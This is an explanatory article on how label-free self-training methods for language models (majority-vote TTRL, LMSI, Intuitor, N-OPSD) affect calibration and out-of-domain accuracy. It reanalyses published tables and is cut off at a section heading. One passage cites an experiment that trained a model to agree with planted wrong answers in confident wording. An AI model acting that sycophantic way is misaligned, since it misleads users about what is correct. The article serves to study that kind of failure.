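# Calibration collapse in annotation-free self-distillation and self-evolution of language models

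## How does a language model train itself without labels, and how is its confidence measured?

Annotation-free training continues a language model's training on questions that come without answers. Developers usually improve a model after its initial training with labelled material, meaning solutions that people wrote or answer keys that a program can check against. Such material costs money, and in specialised fields only experts can produce it. Annotation-free methods instead take their training signal from the model itself. Researchers call this self-evolution when the model's own outputs serve as the supervision, often over many updates or rounds. A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a probability for every entry in its vocabulary.

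This often raises accuracy, even though nobody has told the model which answers are right. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, but some of these methods can leave a model more confident than its accuracy warrants. Chen and Li (2026), in *Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation*, call this calibration collapse, a descriptive term with no agreed threshold. Some methods also reduce accuracy out of domain, that is, on subjects or tasks other than those in the training run. How bad either effect looks depends a good deal on what the training rewards and what counts as confidence.

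### One question, eight answers

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, illustrate the basic idea with a restaurant bill. A family orders a $10 appetizer and four $20 entrees, then adds a 20% tip, for a total of $108. If a model answers the question eight times, its attempts differ because it picks each token by a random draw from its probabilities. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning, is called a rollout. Five rollouts might end in 108, two in 96 (they add the tip to the entrees and forget the appetizer) and one in 90 (it leaves out the tip). The 96 is a real error from the paper, but the counts are made up.

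Without an answer key, a program can only count how often each answer appears across the rollouts. The most frequent answer here is 108, with a vote share of 5/8. It becomes the pseudo-label, which training treats as correct although nobody has checked it. In this case the pseudo-label is correct, but if five rollouts had left out the appetizer, it would have been the wrong answer, 96.

This procedure is usually called majority vote, although the winning answer doesn't need a majority. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in a footnote to *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that the most frequent answer wins even without more than half the votes, so three out of eight can be enough. The vote also needs answers that a program can match exactly, such as numbers or option letters. It doesn't work for essays, because no two are likely to be identical. *Semantic Voting* (2025)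 aims to remove this restriction for open-ended tasks.

The vote is worth trusting because it is more accurate than a single answer. Voting was introduced, under the name self-consistency, as a way to answer questions rather than to train models. Huang and colleagues cite a rise in accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4% from voting alone on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Before any training on the votes, they also plotted vote share against accuracy on the GSM8K training questions. Answers with a larger share were right more often, and the match was close enough that they describe the vote share as well calibrated.

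A majority vote over a handful of rollouts is a noisy estimate, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats its reliability as varying from question to question. The vote also discards information. A 5-to-3 result and an 8-to-0 result produce the same pseudo-label, so the disagreement in the first is lost before training starts. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mainly criticizes majority voting for this loss.

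### Four ways to train on the answers

The oldest of the four families is plain imitation. For their method, LMSI (Language Model Self-Improved), Huang and colleagues sampled 32 rollouts per training question from PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They kept only the rollouts that reached the most common answer. Each one went into the training set in four versions: with or without worked examples before the question, and with the reasoning written out or only the answer. One question could yield up to 128 training texts. They then applied ordinary fine-tuning, which raises the probability of every token in those texts. Accuracy on GSM8K, measured with voting at test time both before and after fine-tuning, rose from 74.4% to 82.1%.

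LMSI does not directly penalise rollouts that lose the vote. They become less likely only because probabilities have to sum to one. A question with a unanimous vote also supplies more training text than one with a split vote, since more of its rollouts are kept. Huang and colleagues sampled from the original model at temperature 0.7 and from the trained model at 1.2. A high sampling temperature flattens the token probabilities, while a low one concentrates them on the most likely tokens. In hindsight, the higher setting would fit a model whose rollouts had grown more alike.

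*TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning; Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaced imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a rule scores the model's outputs and the update makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model trains on the test questions without their answers. It produces 64 rollouts for each question, and a rollout earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common answer among the 64 and 0 otherwise. The update uses 32 of the rollouts.

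The update itself usually comes from an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group. If a group of $G$ rollouts earns the rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, rollout $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. In the restaurant example, the rewards are five ones and three zeros, with a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each of the five rollouts whose answer is 108 therefore gets an advantage of +0.77, and each of the other three gets −1.29. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, including those in the sensible first line of a calculation that later goes wrong.

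Dividing by the spread of rewards in a group makes the advantages larger when the spread is smaller, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the algorithm's biases. When seven of eight answers agree, the dissenting answer gets an advantage of −2.65. GRPO also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and normally adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Chen and Li set that penalty to zero in their own TTRL runs.

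TTRL repeats the vote as the model changes, so better rollouts can produce better pseudo-labels. This is its main advantage over one round of imitation. Zuo and colleagues used it to raise the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model from Alibaba, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition problems. The gain is surprising because the first votes on those problems were right only 37% of the time. They explain it by what they call a "Lucky Hit", in which a wrong rollout correctly receives a reward of 0 because its answer differs from the pseudo-label, even if the pseudo-label is also wrong. As a result, 92% of the initial rewards were correct.

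Most of the rewards can be correct even when the winning answer is wrong, provided the wrong answers are scattered. Suppose none of eight rollouts gives the true answer, two agree on a wrong answer, and the other six each give a different wrong answer. Six of the eight rewards are then correct. If instead five rollouts share a wrong answer, two share another and one is right, only two rewards are correct, and the right rollout is penalized. In the AIME run, the most frequent answer initially made up just 16.6% of all predictions, and reward accuracy stayed above 75% as training went on. Weak models can do far worse. In *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025), a model with half a billion parameters trained this way fell from 23.4% to zero on a standard set of mathematics problems.

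The third family drops the vote. Intuitor, the method that Zhao and colleagues built, keeps GRPO but uses the model's own certainty as the reward. To state it one needs the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

It is zero when the two agree and grows when $Q$ gives little probability to things that $P$ considers likely. Let $U$ be the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. For a question $q$ and a rollout $o$ of length $|o|$, with $o_{<i}$ as the part before position $i$, the reward is

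$$\text{self-certainty}(o\mid q)=\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,o_{<i})\big).$$

Self-certainty is how far the model's next-token probabilities are from uniform at each position, averaged over the rollout. With a toy vocabulary of two tokens, a 50/50 split scores 0, a 90/10 split 0.51, and a 99/1 split 1.61. Intuitor samples seven rollouts per problem, and training makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely.

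Intuitor rewards certainty because language models tend to be less certain on problems they cannot solve, so certainty carries some information about quality. The method does not need to compare final answers, so it can also be applied to writing code. But its formula does not include correctness. If one of the two rollouts with the answer 96 is the most fluent and certain of the group, Intuitor will reinforce it regardless of the other rollouts' answers.

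Self-distillation, the fourth family, replaces the single score per rollout with guidance at every token. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a stronger teacher. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question and generates a rollout. The teacher is given extra text, called the teacher context. It generates no text, but computes next-token probabilities at each position in the student's rollout. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The method is called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD) because the student is trained on text it generates itself.

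In the version that Chen and Li use, the loss is

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\mathrm{KL}\Big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\;\Big\|\;\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ the student's rollout, $y_{<t}$ everything in it before position $t$, and $c$ the teacher context. The bar over the second $\theta$ marks a copy of the weights that the gradient does not update. Training samples a question, lets the student answer, and adds up, over every position, how far the student's next-token probabilities are from those of the teacher, the better-informed copy. Suppose the student is about to calculate a tip and gives 60% to taking it on the whole bill and 40% to taking it on the entrees, while the teacher gives 80% and 20%. The divergence at that point is about 0.10, and it reaches zero once the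 student also gives 80% and 20%, an intermediate target that a reward of 1 or 0 does not provide.

The order of the two distributions matters somewhat. With the student first, as here, the loss mainly penalizes the student for assigning probability to continuations that are unlikely under the teacher. Reversing the order would penalize the student for assigning too little probability to continuations that are plausible under the teacher.

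As first published, OPSD needs labels because the teacher's context is a reference solution. At least two methods remove this need. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the vote. If at least half of the rollouts reach the winning answer, the method shows the teacher the longest of them and trains the student only on the rollouts that disagreed. In the restaurant example, five of the eight rollouts agree, so the teacher sees the longest of the five solutions that end in 108, and the student receives corrections on the other three. Chen and Li instead show the teacher ten other questions from the same domain with solutions that the model itself wrote, and use no vote at this step. They choose these examples because they activate similar neurons.

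These methods respond differently to an easy question on which all eight rollouts answer 108. LMSI trains on all eight. TTRL learns nothing from them, because every reward equals the mean and so every advantage is zero. The same thing happens in GRPO with correct labels. In one run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, more than half of the batches had no reward differences left within 100 steps. Intuitor still learns, because rollouts with the same answer differ in self-certainty. Li and colleagues skip the question because there is no disagreement to correct. Chen and Li's version can still learn from it, because teacher and student may assign different probabilities to the tokens leading to the same answer.

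### Putting a number on calibration

Write $C$ for the confidence attached to an answer and $Z$ for its correctness, 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TTCL*, define perfect calibration as

$$\Pr(Z=1\mid C=c)=c$$

for every value $c$. No finite test can check every value, so the standard measure sorts $N$ answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence and takes the average gap. This is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

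$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\Big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\Big|.$$

Here $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the fraction of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their mean confidence. A lower ECE is better. Because ECE uses the absolute value, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence $c_i$ and outcome $z_i$, $\frac1N\sum_i(c_i-z_i)^2$. It requires no bins, and it penalizes a confident error much more than a hesitant one.

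Discrimination is a different property, the extent to which right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) explain as a bet in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. A bettor draws one right and one wrong answer at random and bets that the right one has higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

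An invented example shows how these can move in the opposite direction from accuracy. A model answers 100 questions with eight rollouts each, and the winning answer's vote share serves as its confidence. On half of the questions, all eight rollouts agree and the answer is right 90% of the time. On the other half, the winning answer gets five of the eight votes and is right 60% of the time. The majority answer is right on 75 questions overall. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 0.10 on the first half and 0.025 on the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.025 = 0.0625.

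Then training makes every vote unanimous, and 77 of the 100 answers are right.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the majority answer | 75% | 77% |
| ECE | 0.0625 | 0.23 |
| Brier score | 0.170 | 0.230 |
| AUROC | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The model improved on the measure in the first row but got worse on the others. Before training, the half of the questions with split votes contained 20 of the 25 errors, so a user could have sent that half to a human checker. After training, the votes no longer distinguish the 23 errors from the 77 right answers, and the worse AUROC reflects this.

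Measuring accuracy per rollout would make the training look even better. In the split half, three of the eight rollouts were wrong even when the majority answer was right. The average rollout in this example was right between 64% and 71% of the time before training, depending on what the minority rollouts said, and 77% of the time after. Most of that gain comes from the rollouts agreeing with each other more. When a study reports the mean accuracy of single rollouts, as many do, part of any improvement may come from the model always giving what used to be its majority answer.

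The 0.23 in the table is no accident of the example. If a model is unanimous on every question, every vote share is 1, every answer falls into the top bin, and the sum has one term left:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=|\,\mathrm{acc}-1\,|=1-\mathrm{acc}.$$

A fully unanimous model has a vote-share ECE equal to its error rate. It can lower that ECE only by getting more questions right, because its vote share is always 100%. On physics questions, the untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in Chen and Li's experiments has an average accuracy of 80.2% and an ECE of 0.095. If training made it unanimous on every question without changing its accuracy, its ECE would roughly double to 0.198. The ECE of an untrained model that makes more errors can rise further.

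### Three things that go by the name of confidence

So far, confidence has meant the vote share. Chen and Li measure it by sampling eight rollouts per question at temperature 0.6 and dividing the number of votes for the winning answer by eight. They use 15 bins of equal width, but only eight values are possible, and each falls in its own bin.

Other studies use the answer probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the answer token. For multiple-choice questions, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, take the log-probability of each option letter, subtract that letter's average over the whole test (because models are biased towards some letters whatever the question), and rescale the results to sum to one. This method needs no repeated sampling, but it is sensitive to rounding. Their untrained model of 1.7 billion parameters gave the chosen option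 a probability of at least 0.999999 on 283 of 600 questions, so rounding would have turned much of the ranking into ties.

The third reading, used by Zhang and colleagues, is stated confidence, the figure a model writes with its answer, such as "80%". It can far exceed the model's accuracy. On NQ, a set of factual questions, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was right 9.6% of the time and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.873, so it must have claimed near-certainty on almost every question.

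The vote share and the percentage that the model writes after its answer are different quantities. The vote share depends on the sampling temperature. Zuo and colleagues note that a model's output is more random at a temperature of 1.0 than at 0.6, and more random rollouts will usually agree less often. The written percentage need not fall by the same amount. Because the weights are the same at either temperature, a vote-share ECE partly reflects the sampling settings, and two such figures are comparable only if the temperature and the number of rollouts match.

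The vote share measures how often separate lines of reasoning reach the same answer. If the model has already written out its reasoning, the probability of an answer token mostly reflects how strongly that one line of reasoning points to its conclusion. This probability can be close to 1 in every rollout even when the rollouts contradict each other. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly all the probability falls on a single token. Stated confidence is generated text, and it depends on how the model has learned to write such figures.

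A result for one measure of confidence therefore need not hold for another. TTRL rewards agreement between rollouts, so it acts most directly on the vote share. Whether it also changes the percentage that a model writes after its answer has to be tested separately. In one run of repeated self-training, Sumit and colleagues held the randomness of the model's generated answers steady, but its confidence on multiple-choice letters still fell by 0.073. This was a single run, but it is reason to be wary of inferring calibration from output entropy (the standard measure of that randomness), which many training papers plot.

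### Two traps in the measurements

The winning answer's share of eight rollouts overstates the model's probability of giving that answer. If a model gives each of two answers with probability 0.50, eight rollouts will split 4 to 4 only 27% of the time. Otherwise, one answer wins by chance. On average, the winner gets 5.09 votes, a share of about 0.64. With 64 rollouts, the average share would be 0.55.

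So a 5-to-3 vote is weak evidence that the model favours the winning answer. With few rollouts, the bias can also hide part of the calibration damage done by training. For example, if a model splits 50/50 between two answers, one of which is right, and neither is more likely to be, the winner is right half the time and the model is perfectly calibrated. Measured with eight rollouts, however, its ECE is about 0.14. If training then makes the model always give one of the two answers, still right half the time, the ECE is 0.50, with no sampling bias because every rollout agrees. The measured ECE rises by 0.36, but the true increase is 0.50.

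ECE has a problem of its own, which is that it mixes the overall level of confidence with its ranking. The level is cheap to fix. Before a model turns its internal scores $z$ into probabilities, one can divide them all by a number $T$,

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

and a $T$ above 1 makes every answer less confident. This is temperature scaling. It uses the same kind of number as the sampling temperature, but here it only corrects the reported confidence and leaves the chosen answer alone. Fitting $T$ usually takes a modest set of labelled questions. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, the fitted temperatures ran from 2.7 to 9.0, and one such number per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The ranking of items by confidence did not change at all, and neither did the rates of false alarms and misses.

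In the 100-question example, suppose we replace every confidence of 100% with 77% after training. Calibration becomes perfect, with the ECE falling from 0.23 to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.50 because a constant confidence cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score, which depends on both calibration and ranking, is 0.177. Correcting the original model instead, by reporting 90% for the unanimous half of the questions and 60% for the split half, would have given a better Brier score of 0.165. The trained model scores worse because it has lost the ranking, which rescaling its confidences cannot restore.

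Sumit and colleagues first calibrate the starting model, which takes a temperature of about 10.5, then keep that temperature fixed and record how far confidence drifts from accuracy during training. They do not compare raw ECE before and after training because the starting model was right on 57.3% of the questions with a mean confidence of 96.3%. Almost any change that lowers such a model's confidence will improve its ECE, whether or not that confidence has become more informative. They report AUROC separately.

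According to *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, rescaling is ineffective when nearly all the probability sits on one token, because the remaining differences between scores are mostly noise. Rescaling is also guaranteed to preserve the ranking of questions by confidence only when it applies an order-preserving correction to the final confidence score. With more than two options, changing the temperature can change that ranking. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) found that one well-chosen temperature improved both calibration and discrimination. It applied the temperature to every token but measured confidence in the meaning of whole answers, so changing the temperature could alter how probability was spread over competing answers.

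## How much do calibration and out-of-domain accuracy suffer under each method?

Chen and Li tested all four families of method on the same model and tests, using LMSI, TTRL, Intuitor and their own self-distillation method, N-OPSD (neuron on-policy self-distillation). Their comparison is therefore the most direct evidence of how much harm each family does.

Chen and Li tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons at length before it answers, on six domains. Biology, materials science, physics and chemistry come from SciKnowEval, a multiple-choice science benchmark. In Edu-Feedback, the model sorts pieces of educational feedback into two quality classes. MMLU-Pro is a harder multiple-choice test covering many subjects. For each method, they trained a separate copy of the model on each domain, then tested every copy on held-out questions from all six, which gave one in-domain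 result and five out-of-domain results per copy. "Out-of-domain" is used loosely here, since chemistry questions count as out-of-domain for a copy trained on biology, even though they come from the same benchmark and have the same format.

Accuracy is the average over single rollouts, and ECE uses the vote share among eight rollouts. The two columns below show changes in percentage points, calculated from their full results.

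| | Copies trained | Accuracy, all tests | Change in domain | Change out of domain | ECE, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 72.42% | – | – | 0.184 |
| LMSI | 6 | 68.08% | −0.5 | −5.1 | not in the full table |
| TTRL | 6 | 73.29% | +1.0 | +0.8 | 0.192 |
| Intuitor | 5 | 71.70% | +1.6 | −1.2 | 0.206 |
| N-OPSD | 6 | 73.51% | +2.0 | +0.9 | 0.182 |

Chen and Li write in their abstract that earlier methods based on fine-tuning and on GRPO lose accuracy out of domain, that reward-based reinforcement learning inflates calibration error, and that N-OPSD does better on both. Their own tables support only some of these claims.

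### Where accuracy falls

Averaging over the trained copies gives these accuracies on each test set, in per cent:

| Test set | Untrained | LMSI | TTRL | Intuitor | N-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 73.98 | 72.12 | 74.63 | 74.63 | 74.40 |
| Materials | 71.12 | 69.31 | 72.91 | 72.73 | 73.39 |
| Physics | 80.20 | 76.37 | 83.39 | 83.04 | 83.14 |
| Chemistry | 72.11 | 68.30 | 72.33 | 72.05 | 72.44 |
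| Edu-Feedback | 64.95 | 63.73 | 64.90 | 58.44 | 66.47 |
| MMLU-Pro | 72.16 | 58.62 | 71.60 | 69.32 | 71.21 |

LMSI does by far the most harm. Its copies lost an average of 13.5 points on MMLU-Pro, or 15.5 if we exclude the copy trained on MMLU-Pro, which lost only 3.6. The out-of-domain loss depends heavily on the training domain. More than half of the total comes from the copy trained on Edu-Feedback, which gained 2.0 points on its own task and lost between 11 and 23 points on each of the others. Without that copy, the average out-of-domain loss is 3.0 points. The copy trained on MMLU-Pro gained a point on the other five tests.

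Intuitor's accuracy loss is narrower and comes entirely from Edu-Feedback and MMLU-Pro. On science tests outside their own training subject, its copies gained about 1.1 points. The copies trained on biology, physics and chemistry each lost nine or ten points on Edu-Feedback and ended near 55%, on a task with two possible answers where guessing would score about 50%. The copies trained on materials and on MMLU-Pro lost 1.1 and 2.0 points on Edu-Feedback.

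TTRL uses GRPO, yet its average out-of-domain accuracy rose, and all six copies finished with a higher overall average than the untrained model. On Edu-Feedback and MMLU-Pro, copies trained on a different dataset lost 0.35 points on average, mostly because the copy trained on Edu-Feedback lost 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro. The abstract attributes out-of-domain loss to GRPO-based methods, which fits Intuitor but not TTRL, and LMSI lost more than Intuitor.

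This leaves N-OPSD with little advantage in accuracy. Out of domain, it gained 0.9 points to TTRL's 0.8. Its 0.22-point lead in the overall average comes almost entirely from one of 36 results. The N-OPSD copy trained on Edu-Feedback gained 7.2 points on that task, while TTRL's gained nothing. That in-domain gain is impressive, but it is weak evidence that N-OPSD preserves other abilities. On MMLU-Pro, N-OPSD copies trained on other tasks lost 1.1 points, slightly more than TTRL's 0.6. Across the five training domains for which every method has a copy, TTRL is slightly ahead, with an overall gain of 0.96 points against 0.85.

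N-OPSD's in-domain gains are also uneven. They come from Edu-Feedback, physics and materials, while scores on biology, chemistry and MMLU-Pro change by about a tenth of a point or less.

The physics gains may not come from learning physics. All 17 copies trained with TTRL, Intuitor or N-OPSD gained between 2.0 and 3.7 points on physics, whatever they had trained on. Of TTRL's six copies, the one trained on physics gained less than any other, including the one trained on Edu-Feedback, and judging educational feedback seems unlikely to teach a model physics. A likelier cause is something common to all these runs, perhaps more uniform formatting, fewer unfinished answers, or rollouts that agree more often. About two thirds of TTRL's out-of-domain gain comes from the physics test set, so it is safer to conclude that TTRL did no harm on average than that its training transferred to other subjects.

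### Where calibration error rises

The same averages for ECE are available for three of the methods:

| Test set | Untrained | TTRL | Intuitor | N-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.195 | 0.204 | 0.208 | 0.199 |
| Materials | 0.213 | 0.218 | 0.221 | 0.209 |
| Physics | 0.095 | 0.118 | 0.125 | 0.116 |
| Chemistry | 0.173 | 0.174 | 0.179 | 0.164 |
| Edu-Feedback | 0.246 | 0.245 | 0.297 | 0.219 |
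| MMLU-Pro | 0.184 | 0.191 | 0.207 | 0.185 |

TTRL raises expected calibration error (ECE), as reported in the abstract, but by less than 0.01 on average. ECE rose in 26 of its 36 results and fell in nine. The largest single rise was 0.029, for the copy trained on materials and tested on physics. The copy trained on chemistry had the largest average rise, 0.013.

Intuitor raised ECE by 0.022 on average, about three times as much as TTRL, and the rise was concentrated in the same copies that lost accuracy. ECE rose by an average of 0.030 to 0.039 in the copies trained on biology, physics and chemistry and by 0.007 in the copy trained on materials, but did not rise in the one trained on MMLU-Pro. The most extreme result in the comparison was on Edu-Feedback, where the ECE of the copy trained on physics went from 0.246 to 0.341. The copies trained on chemistry and biology reached 0.319 and 0.312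 on the same test.

Intuitor's average covers five copies because Chen and Li dropped the Edu-Feedback run, which showed no improvement at any validation step. The published figures don't show how that run would have changed the average, but LMSI's Edu-Feedback copy was by far the worst of its six, so leaving the run out may well make Intuitor look better than it is.

N-OPSD's overall ECE ends 0.002 below the untrained model's, and Edu-Feedback accounts for all of that improvement. Every N-OPSD copy lowered ECE on Edu-Feedback, by 0.027 on average. On the other five test sets taken together, ECE rose by about 0.003, compared with 0.009 for TTRL. N-OPSD therefore appears to keep a small advantage over TTRL even without Edu-Feedback, which accounts for almost half of the gap between the two methods. On physics the advantage nearly disappears, with ECE rising by 0.021 under N-OPSD and 0.023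 under TTRL. Chen and Li acknowledge that N-OPSD can still increase ECE on some of the science tests.

The full ECE table has no rows for LMSI, but the paper's summary table includes it. There, the copy trained on materials had its in-domain ECE rise from 0.213 to 0.225. On the other five tests, its ECE rose by only 0.001, to 0.179, although its accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points. Because ECE barely changed while accuracy dropped that far, the copy's votes must have become more scattered, so it got worse at answering without getting noticeably more overconfident.

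### How far ECE could have risen

ECE rose by only 0.008, but it had limited room to rise. When a model is overconfident throughout, its vote-share ECE is highest when all its votes agree, where it equals the error rate. The untrained model got 72.4% right, so its ECE could reach at most about 0.276 at that level of accuracy. It was already 0.184, so even total unanimity would have added only about 0.09.

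The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how much the rollouts agreed. When confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the absolute values in the ECE formula drop out, and

$$\text{mean vote share}=\text{accuracy}+\mathrm{ECE}.$$

For the untrained model, the sum is 0.724 + 0.184, or about 0.91. It is about 0.92 for N-OPSD and Intuitor and a little under 0.93 for TTRL. These sums are approximate because the formula uses the accuracy of the majority answer, which is usually somewhat higher than the published single-rollout accuracy. They still suggest that the untrained model's votes were already close to unanimous. TTRL removed nearly a fifth of the roughly 9% of votes that went to losing answers.

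The change was much bigger on physics, where the estimated vote share rose from 0.90 to about 0.95 under all three methods, so roughly half of the disagreement disappeared. ECE rose by only 0.02 to 0.03 because accuracy rose too. Anyone using split votes to pick out doubtful physics answers would find about half as many. N-OPSD did not visibly limit this loss of disagreement.

Intuitor's calibration failures on Edu-Feedback, the largest in the study, occurred mainly because accuracy fell and confidence fell much less. For the copy trained on physics, accuracy fell from 65.0% to 54.8% while ECE rose by 0.095. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an estimated vote share of 0.90 before training and 0.89 after, so the model was about as confident as before but wrong more often. For the copies trained on biology and chemistry, the estimated vote share fell by two or three points and accuracy by nine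 or ten. TTRL's much smaller rise in ECE comes from growing agreement instead.

This is a known weakness of ECE for comparing models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) compares models before and after controlling for differences in accuracy. In one comparison, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model is right 41.6% of the time with long reasoning and 31.3% without it. Its raw ECE is slightly better with the reasoning (0.168 against 0.184), but under one of the paper's accuracy-controlled measures, its calibration is worse with the reasoning (0.215 against 0.140). Chen and Li don't control for accuracy, so part of the gap between Intuitor and TTRL reflects accuracy. By the rough estimate above, the two methods end with almost the same level of agreement between rollouts.

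### How firm the numbers are

All the results so far come from one model with 4 billion parameters. Chen and Li list this as a limitation and leave open whether the benefits carry over to larger models. Their tables include no error bars or repeated runs with different random seeds, so readers can't directly tell how much of a 0.01 difference in ECE is due to chance.

Edu-Feedback has 1,000 test questions. With accuracy near 65% and rollouts that mostly agree, the standard error from the choice of questions alone is about 1.5 percentage points. Comparing two models on the same questions reduces this error, but a difference of a few tenths of a point on a single test set could still easily be noise. The averages over 36 results are less noisy, but noisier than averages over 36 independent results would be, because all the copies of a method answer the same test questions.

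Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tested whether a change in ECE could be sampling noise, a check that is missing here. Sahoo used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to agree with planted wrong answers, with an additional reward for confident wording. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, ECE rose from 0.097 (95% interval from resampling the questions, 0.075 to 0.126) to 0.103 (0.082 to 0.135). In a permutation test, chance would produce a difference of that size fairly often (p = 0.38). Sahoo measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters, so the intervals don't carry over exactly to TTRL. But the rise of 0.006 is close to TTRL's average, and a single test of 1,000 questions couldn't distinguish it from noise.

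TTRL's rise is more believable than it would be from that comparison alone, because it appears in the average of all six copies and in every copy's physics result. N-OPSD's improvement on Edu-Feedback is also consistent across copies. The accuracy ranking of TTRL and N-OPSD does not have this support.

Training was also short. N-OPSD ran for 150 steps with 16 questions per step, and TTRL made one pass over its training questions, with eight votes per question where Zuo and colleagues used 64. For TTRL, Chen and Li kept the checkpoint with the best majority-vote accuracy on validation questions. TTRL trains without labels, but measuring that accuracy requires them, so someone without labels might have kept a worse checkpoint. Longer runs could also do more damage than these figures show.

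Chen and Li measured single-rollout accuracy, majority-vote accuracy and ECE, but not discrimination, which matters to anyone who wants to use the confidence figures. Half of the disagreement on physics seems to have disappeared, and it is unknown whether the remaining half still indicates which answers are wrong.

### Does "calibration collapse" fit?

Chen and Li use the phrase "calibration collapse" in their abstract for the problem that N-OPSD is meant to mitigate. When they discuss their results, they use "calibration cost" and "calibration inflation", which fit the numbers better.

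The phrase "calibration collapse" was in use before their paper. Sahoo used it in a title in April 2026 for the rise of 0.006 just described, and explained it as the state towards which the trend points, in which confidence no longer tracks accuracy. The model had not reached that state. In *EpiCaR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues describe a similar endpoint for repeated self-training, in which models become overconfident and lose the ability to represent uncertainty, and they connect it with the older idea of model collapse. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) uses "calibration degeneration" for the overconfidence that grows during reinforcement learning with checkable answers. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) uses "calibration collapse" in an unrelated sense, for a theorem under which three ways of averaging the Brier score give the same number.

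Other fields have used the phrase "calibration collapse" for much worse failures. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) concerns models that estimate a patient's risk of chronic kidney disease. On 61 test patients from the original data, ranking was perfect, with an AUROC of 1.00. On patients from a different source, where the disease was far less common and seven of the 24 inputs were not routinely recorded, even the best model had an AUROC of 0.579 and an ECE of 0.680, which made its risk estimates close to useless. No result in Chen and Li's tables is nearly that bad, although their vote-share ECE could have reached 0.680 only if accuracy had fallen to about 32%.

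*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* offers a closer comparison. It reports that, before any further training, every language model it examined had an ECE above 0.3 on two years of American school mathematics competitions. Each of Chen and Li's methods averages well below 0.3, as do TTRL and N-OPSD on every individual test set. Only three individual results exceed 0.3, all from Intuitor on Edu-Feedback.

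The comparison is better described as modest inflation with some large local failures. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) reports similarly uneven "calibration collapse" in image classifiers tested on kinds of object missing from their training data. Some broad classes stayed almost perfectly calibrated while others failed completely. The classifiers were most overconfident on classes with few kinds in the training data and remained well calibrated on dogs, which had 117 kinds. An average over all the classes would have hidden this difference, just as Intuitor's overall ECE of 0.206 obscures its ECE of 0.341 on Edu-Feedback.

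## Why does training on majority votes make a model overconfident?

Calibration error tends to rise in TTRL because the method rewards rollouts that match the most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Each update makes the most common answer more likely, so it wins the next vote by a wider margin and is reinforced again. The model therefore grows more confident in its majority answers, including the wrong ones.

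### One cause for the accuracy gain and the calibration loss

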